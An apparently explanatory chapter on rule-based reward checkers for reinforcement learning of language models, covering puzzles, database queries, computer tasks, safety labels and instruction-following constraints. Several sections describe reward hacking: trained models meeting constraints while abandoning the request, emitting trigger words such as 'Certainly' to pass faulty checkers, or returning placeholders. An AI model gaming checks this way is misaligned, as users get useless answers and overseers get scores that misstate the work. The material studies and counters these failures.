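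A rule can check puzzles that a program generates endlessly, such as Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 7, 25 and 50, one way to make 96 is 50 + 25 + 3 × 7. The record holds the numbers and the target, and the checker evaluates the expression. The checker must also confirm that the response uses only the given numbers and uses each at most once. Otherwise, the model could earn the reward by answering "96". The reward doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to a solution or found it by chance.

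**Database queries.** A prompt may ask for a query that finds every customer who ordered in 2025. The prompt is stored with a database and either a reference query or its result. The checker runs the model's query and compares the rows with the reference result. If every customer in the test database ordered in 2025, a query that wrongly returns all customers would pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a simpler use, where the checker looks up the answer to a factual question in a database.

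In **tool and computer tasks**, the model acts as an agent, clicking and typing over many steps, and the checker inspects the result. If the task is to highlight every below-average figure in a spreadsheet, the record holds the instruction, the starting file and a program that opens the finished file and examines its cells. *UI-Mate* (2026) requires such programs to return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference finished state, which catches a checker that rewards doing nothing. A checker can meet this requirement and still fail to match the instruction, so the pipeline tests for that separately.

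| Task | Reference answer | Other stored material | What the checker runs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, final answer | Needed | None | Comparison of two answers | Bad reasoning, lucky guesses |
| Database query | Needed, as a query or its result | Database | The query, then a comparison of rows | Queries that are right only on this database |
| Code | Expected outputs, but no model solution | Test inputs | The program | Untested inputs, readability |
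| Antiderivative | None | Function to integrate | Slope estimates at sampled points | How the model found it |
| Formal proof | None | Formal statement | Proof checker | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Generated puzzle | None | Rules and starting position | Test of each rule | How the model found the solution |
| Computer task | None when the check runs | Starting state and inspection program | Inspection of the final state | Damage along the way |

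### Questions built from documents

Law, medicine and agriculture have plenty of facts but few ready-made problems with short answers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to create such problems from ordinary documents in *Knowledge-to-Verification*. A language model reads the text and extracts a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. The system then picks three linked entities, hides one, and has a model write a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, a graph might link the fungus *Magnaporthe oryzae* to the disease rice blast, and rice blast to the leaves it damages. The question would describe the disease and its effects and ask for the fungus. A rule then compares the response with the hidden name, which serves as the reference answer.

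A model can reach the correct name through poor reasoning, so the researchers added a checklist for each question. A second language model answers yes or no to each item, and the share of yes answers becomes an extra reward. A correct answer earns 6 points and good format earns up to 0.75. The checklist adds at most 1 point, and only if the answer is correct.

On MedQA, a test of medical questions, the full method brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 78.5%. The score fell to 72.2% when the checklist reward no longer depended on a correct answer, and to 66.9% when the answer reward was removed altogether. In that last case, longer responses satisfied more checklist items, so training made responses longer until the computer ran out of memory after about 500 steps. With the answer reward alone, the score was 75.9%, so most of the benefit came from the simple rule that checks the answer.

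Average scores in the three fields also improved on the strongest competing method in most cases. SDR in this table is Synthetic Data RL, which also generates questions with checkable answers:

| Model | Agriculture | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without this training | 69.1 | 66.3 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SDR | 74.9 | 65.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with Knowledge-to-Verification | 78.1 | 68.5 | 83.0 |

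The comparison with SDR is more informative because the Instruct model never trained on the documents. All of these tests have fixed answers, so they can't measure whether the model gives better advice to farmers or patients.

The method needed no human annotation, and preparing the data took about 282 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Its quality depends on the graph's accuracy. Two PhD students found that 97% of 200 sampled entities and 95.5% of 200 sampled relations agreed with their source texts. A language model used as a judge rated only 73% of extracted entities and 81% of relations as accurate. Matching exact names can also reject correct answers. *Pyricularia oryzae* is another name for the rice blast fungus, and a checker given only one name would reject the other.

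Good questions also can't make up for an unsuitable starting model. After training, the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B that Yuan and colleagues used averaged 26% in agriculture, while the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions averaged 60%. The researchers attribute the failure to the pretrained model's tendency to answer too early or fall into endless loops.

### Computer tasks with generated checkers

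A computer task needs an instruction, a working environment and a checking program that are consistent with one another, whereas a mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. An expert can spend hours building one computer task. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to build them.

For each task, an agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One sets up the starting state on a virtual machine, and the other produces a correctly finished state on a second machine. A separate agent, the Discriminator, writes the checking program. The Discriminator can read the task and inspect both machines, but it can't see the Generator's scripts. The researchers separated the roles because an agent that did both jobs tended to write a checker that retraced its own construction steps instead of testing whether the task was complete.

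A task moves forward only if it meets these conditions:

- The setup script runs without an error.
- The script that produces the finished state also runs without an error.
- The checker returns 1 on the finished state.
- The checker returns 0 on the starting state.
- The checker's code contains none of a list of forbidden patterns.

The forbidden patterns include giving credit merely because a file exists and adding points after a comment that assumes the work is correct. The agents have five rounds to meet the conditions. Tasks that still fail are mostly ambiguous or impossible, so more rounds would rarely help.

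A task can pass all five conditions even if its checker measures the wrong thing, so a panel of language models reviewed the tasks that passed and rejected about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the rest, and a model that looks at images judged the final screenshots. For instance, a checker that reads only a chart's values would not notice missing axis labels. When the checker and the image judge disagreed, the task was sent back for repair. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks, which appeared to be unsolvable or too easy. Together, the two stages discarded about one task in eight and left 32,112.

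These tasks run in 110 environments, made up of 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites. Real websites have logins and usage limits, and a training program can't reset them to the same state for every attempt. The imitations can be reset, but they lack the network delays and other faults an agent would meet in practice.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on 10,858 of the tasks, after a warm-up on 3,578 successful demonstrations by Claude. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop work, the smaller model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. Reinforcement learning seems to account for the improvement, because the smaller model scored only about 53% after the demonstrations alone. The models gained less on WebArena, a browser test whose sites were not in the training set, improving by 3.7 and 2.0 points. The researchers did each of the largest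 runs only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

The checkers test only the final state. An agent that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same reward as one that edits it carefully. The difference hardly matters in a spreadsheet exercise, but it would matter a great deal on a computer whose contents people rely on.

### Safety labels on prompts

People disagree about which responses are harmful, which can make safety hard to check with a rule. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem by labelling each prompt as harmful or harmless. The checker looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't" to detect refusals. The reward goes up when the model refuses a harmful request and down when it refuses a harmless one. The model is also rewarded for following a format, in which it reasons about safety in one marked section and answers in another,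 but the reasoning itself is not scored.

This saves a lot of labelling. People still had to decide which requests a model should refuse, but they didn't have to rate its refusals. The researchers sampled eight responses per prompt and went through the data twice, so each label covered 16 responses. Their main training set had 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, plus a smaller collection designed to reveal excessive refusal. Training produced large gains in fewer than 200 steps.

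The rule can't distinguish a useful answer from a useless one that isn't a refusal. For harmless prompts, AlphaAlign therefore adds a reward model that scores helpfulness, so the full method still depends on preference data. The researchers tried the safety rule without the helpfulness score on a pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it too became much better at recognising harmful requests.

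The full method's results on two instruction-tuned Qwen models appear below. An attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful response. WildGuardTest includes prompts designed to get around safety training. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the attack succeeds.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | 31.6% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 0.3% |
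| Successful attacks, PAIR | 67.7% | 4.6% | 44.4% | 0.2% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly | 88.9% | 91.3% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

The larger model became safer, but it also refused harmless requests more often. A Llama model's score on school arithmetic fell by 8.3 points, while both Qwen models improved. The attack results warrant some caution because the evaluation first applied the same refusal check used for the training reward, and only then had a separate safety model judge the responses.

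Matching phrases is a crude way to recognise a refusal. The list of phrases includes "I am not", so a helpful reply that begins "I am not sure which version you have, but" would count as a refusal, and so would a response that apologised and then gave dangerous instructions. Some requests, such as a question about overdoses from a person in distress, need a careful answer that is neither a refusal nor full compliance.

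Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, define success more broadly. Every response must be safe, and only harmful prompts may be refused. They used 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. A guard model, trained to detect harmful text, also checks the policy's reasoning and marks where it becomes unsafe. Training then restarts from that point, so that the policy is trained to recover from its own mistakes. The prompt labels are as simple as AlphaAlign's, but safety can't be checked against a list of phrases, so the reward again depends on a judgement about what the model wrote.

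## Can everyday instructions be checked by rule?

Requests to a chatbot often come with constraints, such as a word limit, a language or a name that has to appear. A program can check these even when it can't judge the rest of the answer, so developers can make almost any request partly checkable by adding constraints like these and scoring each response on them alone.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, gives a typical set: exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" appearing exactly once. Suppose a developer appends these to the request "Explain why the sky is blue." Three short Python functions can check the response:

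```python
import re

def three_paragraphs(text):
    return len(text.strip().split("\n\n")) == 3

def short_paragraphs(text):
    return all(len(p.split()) < 40 for p in text.split("\n\n"))

def therefore_once(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"\btherefore\b", text.lower())) == 1
```

Each function returns true or false and needs no reference answer. The functions don't depend on the request, so the same three would work for a question about tax law. A developer can combine a few dozen types of constraint with a file of ordinary questions to produce a very large number of training prompts. But a response containing only the words "Therefore", "blue" and "sky", each in its own paragraph, would pass all three checks.

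### IFEval and IFBench

Researchers used such functions to test models before using them to train models. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark designed to avoid the expense of human raters and the errors of language models acting as judges. It uses 25 constraint templates, most with blanks to fill in. One requires a given keyword to appear a given number of times, while others forbid commas, require lowercase letters throughout, or fix the closing phrase. To make the benchmark's 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three constraints to each request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand.

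Checking even these constraints by rule can give wrong results. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put that sentence in bold, and a plain text comparison will reject it because of the asterisks used for bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. For the loose score, they check eight versions of each response, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accept the response if any version passes. This can wrongly accept an overlong response, because removing the first line may bring it under its word limit. GPT-4 satisfied every constraint on 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

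By 2025, some models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned its 25 templates instead of the general skill. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One requires two statements in response to every question, and another forbids consecutive words that start with the same letter. The requests came from real conversations that the researchers had held back from public release. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

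Scores have risen considerably since then. In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 had the top score, 83.3%, on Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard. But the ranking doesn't follow general ability. Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59% despite ranking near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index.

### The IF-RLVR recipe

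Pyatkin and colleagues also used constraint checks as a training reward, in a recipe they call IF-RLVR. They wrote 29 further constraint types for training, known as IFTrain, and kept them separate from the 58 in the test. The recipe has four steps:

1. Take a request from the examples used in Tülu 3's supervised training.
2. Append between one and six constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, using a list of known conflicts to avoid contradictions.
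3. Sample 16 responses from the policy and run every constraint's function on each.
4. Add up the results and update the policy with GRPO.

Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs. The reward for a response to a prompt with $n$ constraints is:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the result of the check on constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer can set. If $v_i$ is 1 for a pass and every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints satisfied.

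Partial credit matters because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with identical scores. A model that satisfies each of five constraints 60% of the time, independently, satisfies all five in about 8% of responses. About 52% of groups of eight would therefore contain no success and give no signal under an all-or-nothing reward, whereas fewer than one group in a thousand would have eight equal scores if the reward were summed over the constraints.

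Developers still disagree about whether to give partial credit. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) follows Pyatkin and colleagues in rewarding the fraction of constraints satisfied. *Rufus-Air* and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) give a reward of 1 only when a response meets every requirement. The stricter rule is closer to what users need, since a program that expects data in a fixed format can't use a response that gets everything right except the format. *Rufus-Air* limits wasted training by discarding prompts that a teacher model failed in four attempts and those the policy already passed more than 80% of the time.

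IF-RLVR training raised the IFEval score of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, taken after its DPO stage, from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The paper's introduction gives different figures, 82.4 to 92.2 and 28.9 to 45.9, with starting scores that match the finished Tülu 3 model. The largest improvement was on IFBench's constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1. Constraints that involve counting improved much less, from 45.3 to 53.1.

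None of the IFBench constraints appeared in training, so the model had learned something more general than a set of templates. Further experiments suggest what helped:

- **More constraints per prompt.** Training with five or six at once gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **More types of constraint.** Adding IFEval's templates to IFTrain mostly helped on IFEval itself, but a larger and more varied set also helped on unseen constraints.
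- **A wide range of values.** A model that practised with limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had practised in that range. Training on a range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.
- **Practice across several turns.** In some prompts the model first answers a request and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Mixing these with ordinary prompts raised an instruction-tuned Qwen model's score on single-turn IFBench from 45.9 to 54.8.

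The same functions can label pairs for DPO, although GRPO did better in the researchers' comparison. The researchers also trained pretrained models that had never learned to act as assistants, and asked them to reason before answering. A Qwen model trained this way scored 53.7 on IFBench, compared with 45.9 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval, which tests everyday requests, so it had learned to follow constraints without becoming a useful assistant.

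### When the constraint displaces the request

The Tülu model also became worse at ordinary requests. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

One of its responses shows how this happened. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and would sell 25 more for every yuan off the price. It asks which discount would maximize profit. The appended constraints require at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeatedly printed those five words in bold without mentioning flowers.

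Some constraints make a good answer nearly impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. But the flower shop problem takes only a few lines of algebra (a discount of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan), and the model could have worked the required words into the explanation. It left out the solution because the solution earned no reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the intended task.

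Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the effect more directly. They applied IF-RLVR in five configurations: Tülu 3, and two small Qwen3 models each trained with and without a reasoning mode. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

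Part of the drop in ratings may well occur because constraints make answers worse. On prompts where a model went from failing the constraints to satisfying them, quality fell by 2.05 points. But it also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before training. The constraints can't explain this second decline, because the model had already satisfied them with higher-rated answers.

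*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a separate experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFTrain. After 180 steps the reward had reached its maximum, and the median response on held-out prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some responses consisted of empty headings or one phrase repeated many times. The model's IFBench score rose by 16 points, but its scores fell slightly on two tests that also judge content, by 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench.

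The problem also affects large commercial models and how people compare them. Yoon and colleagues found that leading models with higher IFBench scores tended to give lower-quality answers to the same prompts. For example, when the prompt contained only a request, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 on average. When the prompt also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its rating dropped to 2.00. IFBench counts that reply as a success, so a high ranking may partly reflect a model's tendency to sacrifice answer quality to meet the constraint.

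### The term the reward omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. The probability of a response, given both the request and the constraints, is:

$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x) \times \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so it has no effect on which response is best. Taking logarithms leaves two terms to maximize:

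$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

IF-RLVR rewards only the first, which is high when the response satisfies the constraints that the functions check. It omits the second, which is high when the response would be a natural reply to the request alone.

In one test prompt, a user asks for an explanation of a Python function and adds that no word may appear more than five times. After IF-RLVR training, a Qwen model replied with a single word, "config". That reply satisfies the constraint, so the first term is at its maximum. But a model given only the request, without the word limit, would almost never reply that way, so the second term is very low. Before training, the same model had given a proper explanation that also satisfied the constraint, and IF-RLVR assigns both replies the same reward.

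The KL penalty in the training objective is a poor substitute for the missing term. It keeps the policy close to the starting model, but it compares the two models' behaviour on the request and constraints together, and it holds back every change, including the ones that developers want. Yoon and colleagues tested a stronger penalty on the smallest Qwen model, raising its weight from 0.001 to 0.05. This prevented the loss of response quality mostly by limiting what the model learned. Quality returned to its starting level of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was only 23.00%, compared with 22.22% before training.

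### Adding a preference reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore the request by using a reward model trained on preference data. It affects only responses that have already earned something from the constraint checks. If $V$ is the sum of those checks and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

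The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. If each constraint is worth one point, a good answer that satisfies one constraint earns 2, and a poor answer that satisfies two constraints earns 1.5. The model can therefore gain more by answering well than by satisfying one more constraint.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
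| With IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| With IF-RLVR and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Using a reward model recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. It also requires preference data, which constraint checks were supposed to make unnecessary, and running a second model throughout training. The reward model scores overall quality, so it can't distinguish a response that ignores the request from one that is merely dull.

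### Using the model's own probabilities

Yoon and colleagues estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response given only the request, without adding another model. They use the starting model, which training already keeps in memory for the KL penalty. They average the log-probability over the tokens so that long responses aren't penalized for their length.

Rewarding this number directly failed because the policy learned to repeat phrases, which are very predictable. Its responses grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality dropped to 1.91. The researchers' solution, Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The likelihood of each response is then computed from the request alone. The first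 response's likelihood sets the lower bound, and the second's sets the upper bound.

Suppose the bounds for a prompt are −1.6 and −1.1, and three responses all satisfy every constraint:

| Response | Average log-likelihood | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|
| A one-word reply | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| A full answer | −1.3 | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated many times | −0.6 | 0 |

The one-word reply keeps its reward for satisfying the constraints, the full answer gets a bonus of 0.1, and the repetitive response gets nothing. Even this small bonus can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four responses in a group earn 1.1 and the other four earn 1.0, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed and half had failed. This may help explain why CALIF also preserved quality with bonuses as small as 0.001.

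Across the five configurations, constraint satisfaction averaged 34.64% and response quality 4.59, slightly above its level before training. The researchers' tests on the smallest Qwen model show that both bounds are necessary:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
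| Direct reward for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on tests that use written criteria, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. CALIF needs at most one extra pass through the starting model for each response.

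CALIF achieves less than half of IF-RLVR's average gain in constraint satisfaction, though part of the difference consists of useless replies such as "config". A more serious limitation is that CALIF treats the starting model's usual answer as the standard, so it can protect existing quality but has no independent way to recognise a better answer. If the starting model answers a type of request badly, the range will favour similar bad answers, and a better answer that is more predictable than the upper bound will receive no reward.

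### Combining code with a judge

A third approach is to check more of what the user asked for. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into hard ones, such as length, format and keywords, and soft ones, such as style and content. Code checks the hard constraints, and a language model that reasons step by step checks the soft ones. Each check returns 1 if the response satisfies all the constraints of that type and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

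The division of labour follows from what each checker does well. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave each checker two responses and asked it to pick the one that followed the instructions better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and the language model 31.5%, largely because language models count badly. When it broke only soft constraints, code managed 13.2% and the language model 48.1%. (The test is also called IFBench but has no connection with the benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues.)

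Peng and colleagues built a training set of about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To keep the combinations realistic, they started from existing responses and had a model describe constraints that those responses already satisfied. About 78% of the constraints were soft, so a reward based on code alone would have left most of them unchecked.

Peng and colleagues trained the version of Tülu 3 that had gone through supervised training but not DPO. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, but only to 74.7 when code alone supplied the reward. Its AlpacaEval score also rose, from 7.9 to 22.0. Pyatkin and colleagues found a fall in AlpacaEval instead, but their model started at 33.5 and so had more room to drop. Peng and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, whose AlpacaEval score slipped from 16.6 to 15.5. VerIF seems to avoid most of the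 damage, but these results don't show that it reliably improves answers to ordinary requests.

The method's main drawback is the computing time its judge needs. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter model called QwQ, occupied eight GPUs and took about three minutes per batch, roughly 80% of each training step. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to imitate QwQ, which needed only one GPU and two minutes per batch. The model trained with the smaller judge scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 with QwQ.

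A judge that checks style and content may still miss whether a response does what the user asked. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass the format check by returning `<<title>>`, the placeholder from the instruction. In the paper's method, a judge first identifies what the user wants and then decides whether the response provides it. A response earns a reward only if it passes both this test and the constraint checks.

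To test this, the researchers wrote trap prompts that invite such shortcuts and kept them out of training so that the model couldn't learn to avoid detection. With the judge, the share of trap prompts on which the model took a shortcut fell from 14.53% to 7.60%.

Goldstein and colleagues make the request part of the constraints. Their training prompts ask for a document on a topic, and many of the constraints state what a section must cover. A response that gets the formatting right but contains nothing about the topic earns almost no reward. Responses had shrunk in their training with IFTrain but didn't with these prompts. Scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench rose slightly, but the IFBench score improved by only 0.8 points. A judge model checks whether each section covers its subject, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, with an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement.

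Recent training recipes routinely combine code and judges. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using both for single requests and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench. *Rufus-Air* used 14,000 prompts that code could check completely and 13,000 conversations in which a judge checked what code could not, such as whether a response avoided recommending shellfish to a user who had mentioned an allergy several turns earlier. Its score rose from 63.8 to 77.8 on IFBench and from 45.5 to 62.9 on AdvancedIF, whose expert-written criteria also cover the content of the answer. Training used both sets together, so the results don't show how much each method contributed to the improvement.

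## What happens when the checker is wrong?

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a correct response that the checker rejects, such as "x = 4/2" when the stored answer is 2 and the program compares only the text. A false positive is a wrong response that it accepts, such as a program that passes every test but fails on other inputs. (The flower shop response was a different problem, because the checks gave correct verdicts but ignored the request.)

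### How an error enters the update

Return to the eight responses to 2x + 3 = 7, of which two are correct and six are wrong. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so one mistaken verdict changes all eight advantages:

| Checker's behaviour | Responses accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rejects one correct response | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
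| Accepts one wrong response | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The false negative makes a correct response less likely, while the false positive reinforces a wrong response as strongly as the two correct ones. A false positive does more damage when all eight responses are wrong. A perfect checker would give no signal on that prompt, but a single false positive gives a wrong response an advantage of +2.65, and there is no correct response to reinforce alongside it.

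Over many responses, what matters is how much more often the checker accepts correct responses than wrong ones. If it accepts a fraction $f_+$ of wrong responses and rejects a fraction $f_-$ of correct ones, the difference is $J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$, known as Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how $J$ affects GRPO:

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

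Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the checker's rewards. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, so that $J$ is 0.7. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the average gap between correct and wrong responses falls from 2.31 to 1.57, so learning slows but still goes in the right direction.

In this model, accuracy approaches 100% when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero, and collapses when $J$ is negative. False negatives also slow the last stage of learning. With a perfect checker, the rewards vary less as the policy improves, and dividing by their standard deviation gives the few remaining mistakes more weight. False negatives keep the standard deviation higher, so the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time.

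Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and found that, as predicted, training switched from improving the model to making it worse at $J = 0$. But real training runs end before the theory's long-run prediction applies. At $J = 0.3$, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 when the rewards had no errors.

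### Which mistakes do checkers make?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checker errors. The direction of the errors depends largely on what the checker tests:

| Checker | More common mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored answer | Rejects correct answers | On a set of mathematics problems, rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones |
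| Unit tests | Accept wrong programs | 15.3% of the programs that passed a benchmark's original tests failed a larger set |
| Language model as judge | Accepts wrong answers | On the same mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |

In one exception, a language model wrote tests to repair a faulty set, but 61.9% of the new tests were themselves defective because they rejected a known correct solution.

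Small settings strongly affect which answers a checker accepts. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. The stored answer may also be wrong, and in some environments the policy can tamper with the checker.

A checker's error rates can change during training because the policy's responses change. One checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An error rate measured before training may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate later in training.

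### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted the rewards while training models on short Python problems. In one experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a group of responses, which flips the sign of the group's advantages. If this happens with probability $p$, each advantage averages $(1-p) - p = 1-2p$ times its correct value. At 20% corruption, the average update still has 60% of its normal strength.

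An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than one point on average at corruption rates up to 20%, about two points at 30%, and substantially more at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than the measured one.

Corrupting individual responses did more damage than corrupting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 86.4 with individual corruption, 89.1 with group corruption, and 90.0 with none. One likely reason is that individual corruption can reinforce a wrong answer when every response in a group is wrong. If each of eight scores has a 10% chance of being reversed, at least one wrong answer is marked correct 57% of the time, and the update then reinforces it. Reversing the whole group leaves the scores equal, so there is still no update.

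Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it scored after training with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

Some Qwen models improve even when the reward contains no information. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on problems from a newer competition, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The test questions may have been in the model's pretraining data, or GRPO's clipping may strengthen behaviors that already help it.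 Either way, a higher score doesn't prove that the checker was accurate, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give the policy nothing to learn, because no way of writing a response makes them more likely. Real checkers tend to make the same mistake whenever a response has a certain feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums of decimals, where they could always calculate the true answer. They added one fault at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. The percentage of correct answers afterwards was:

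| Checker used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
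| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points. One that accepted every response containing a particular word lowered it by 21 points or destroyed Qwen's ability to do the task, depending on the word.

The "Certainly" fault caused a plateau. The model learned to open with that word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly, so nearly every response passed. With equal scores, GRPO had no differences left to learn from. The tolerance for near misses had the same effect. By about step 50, the model had learned to get close enough that the checker accepted almost every wrong answer.

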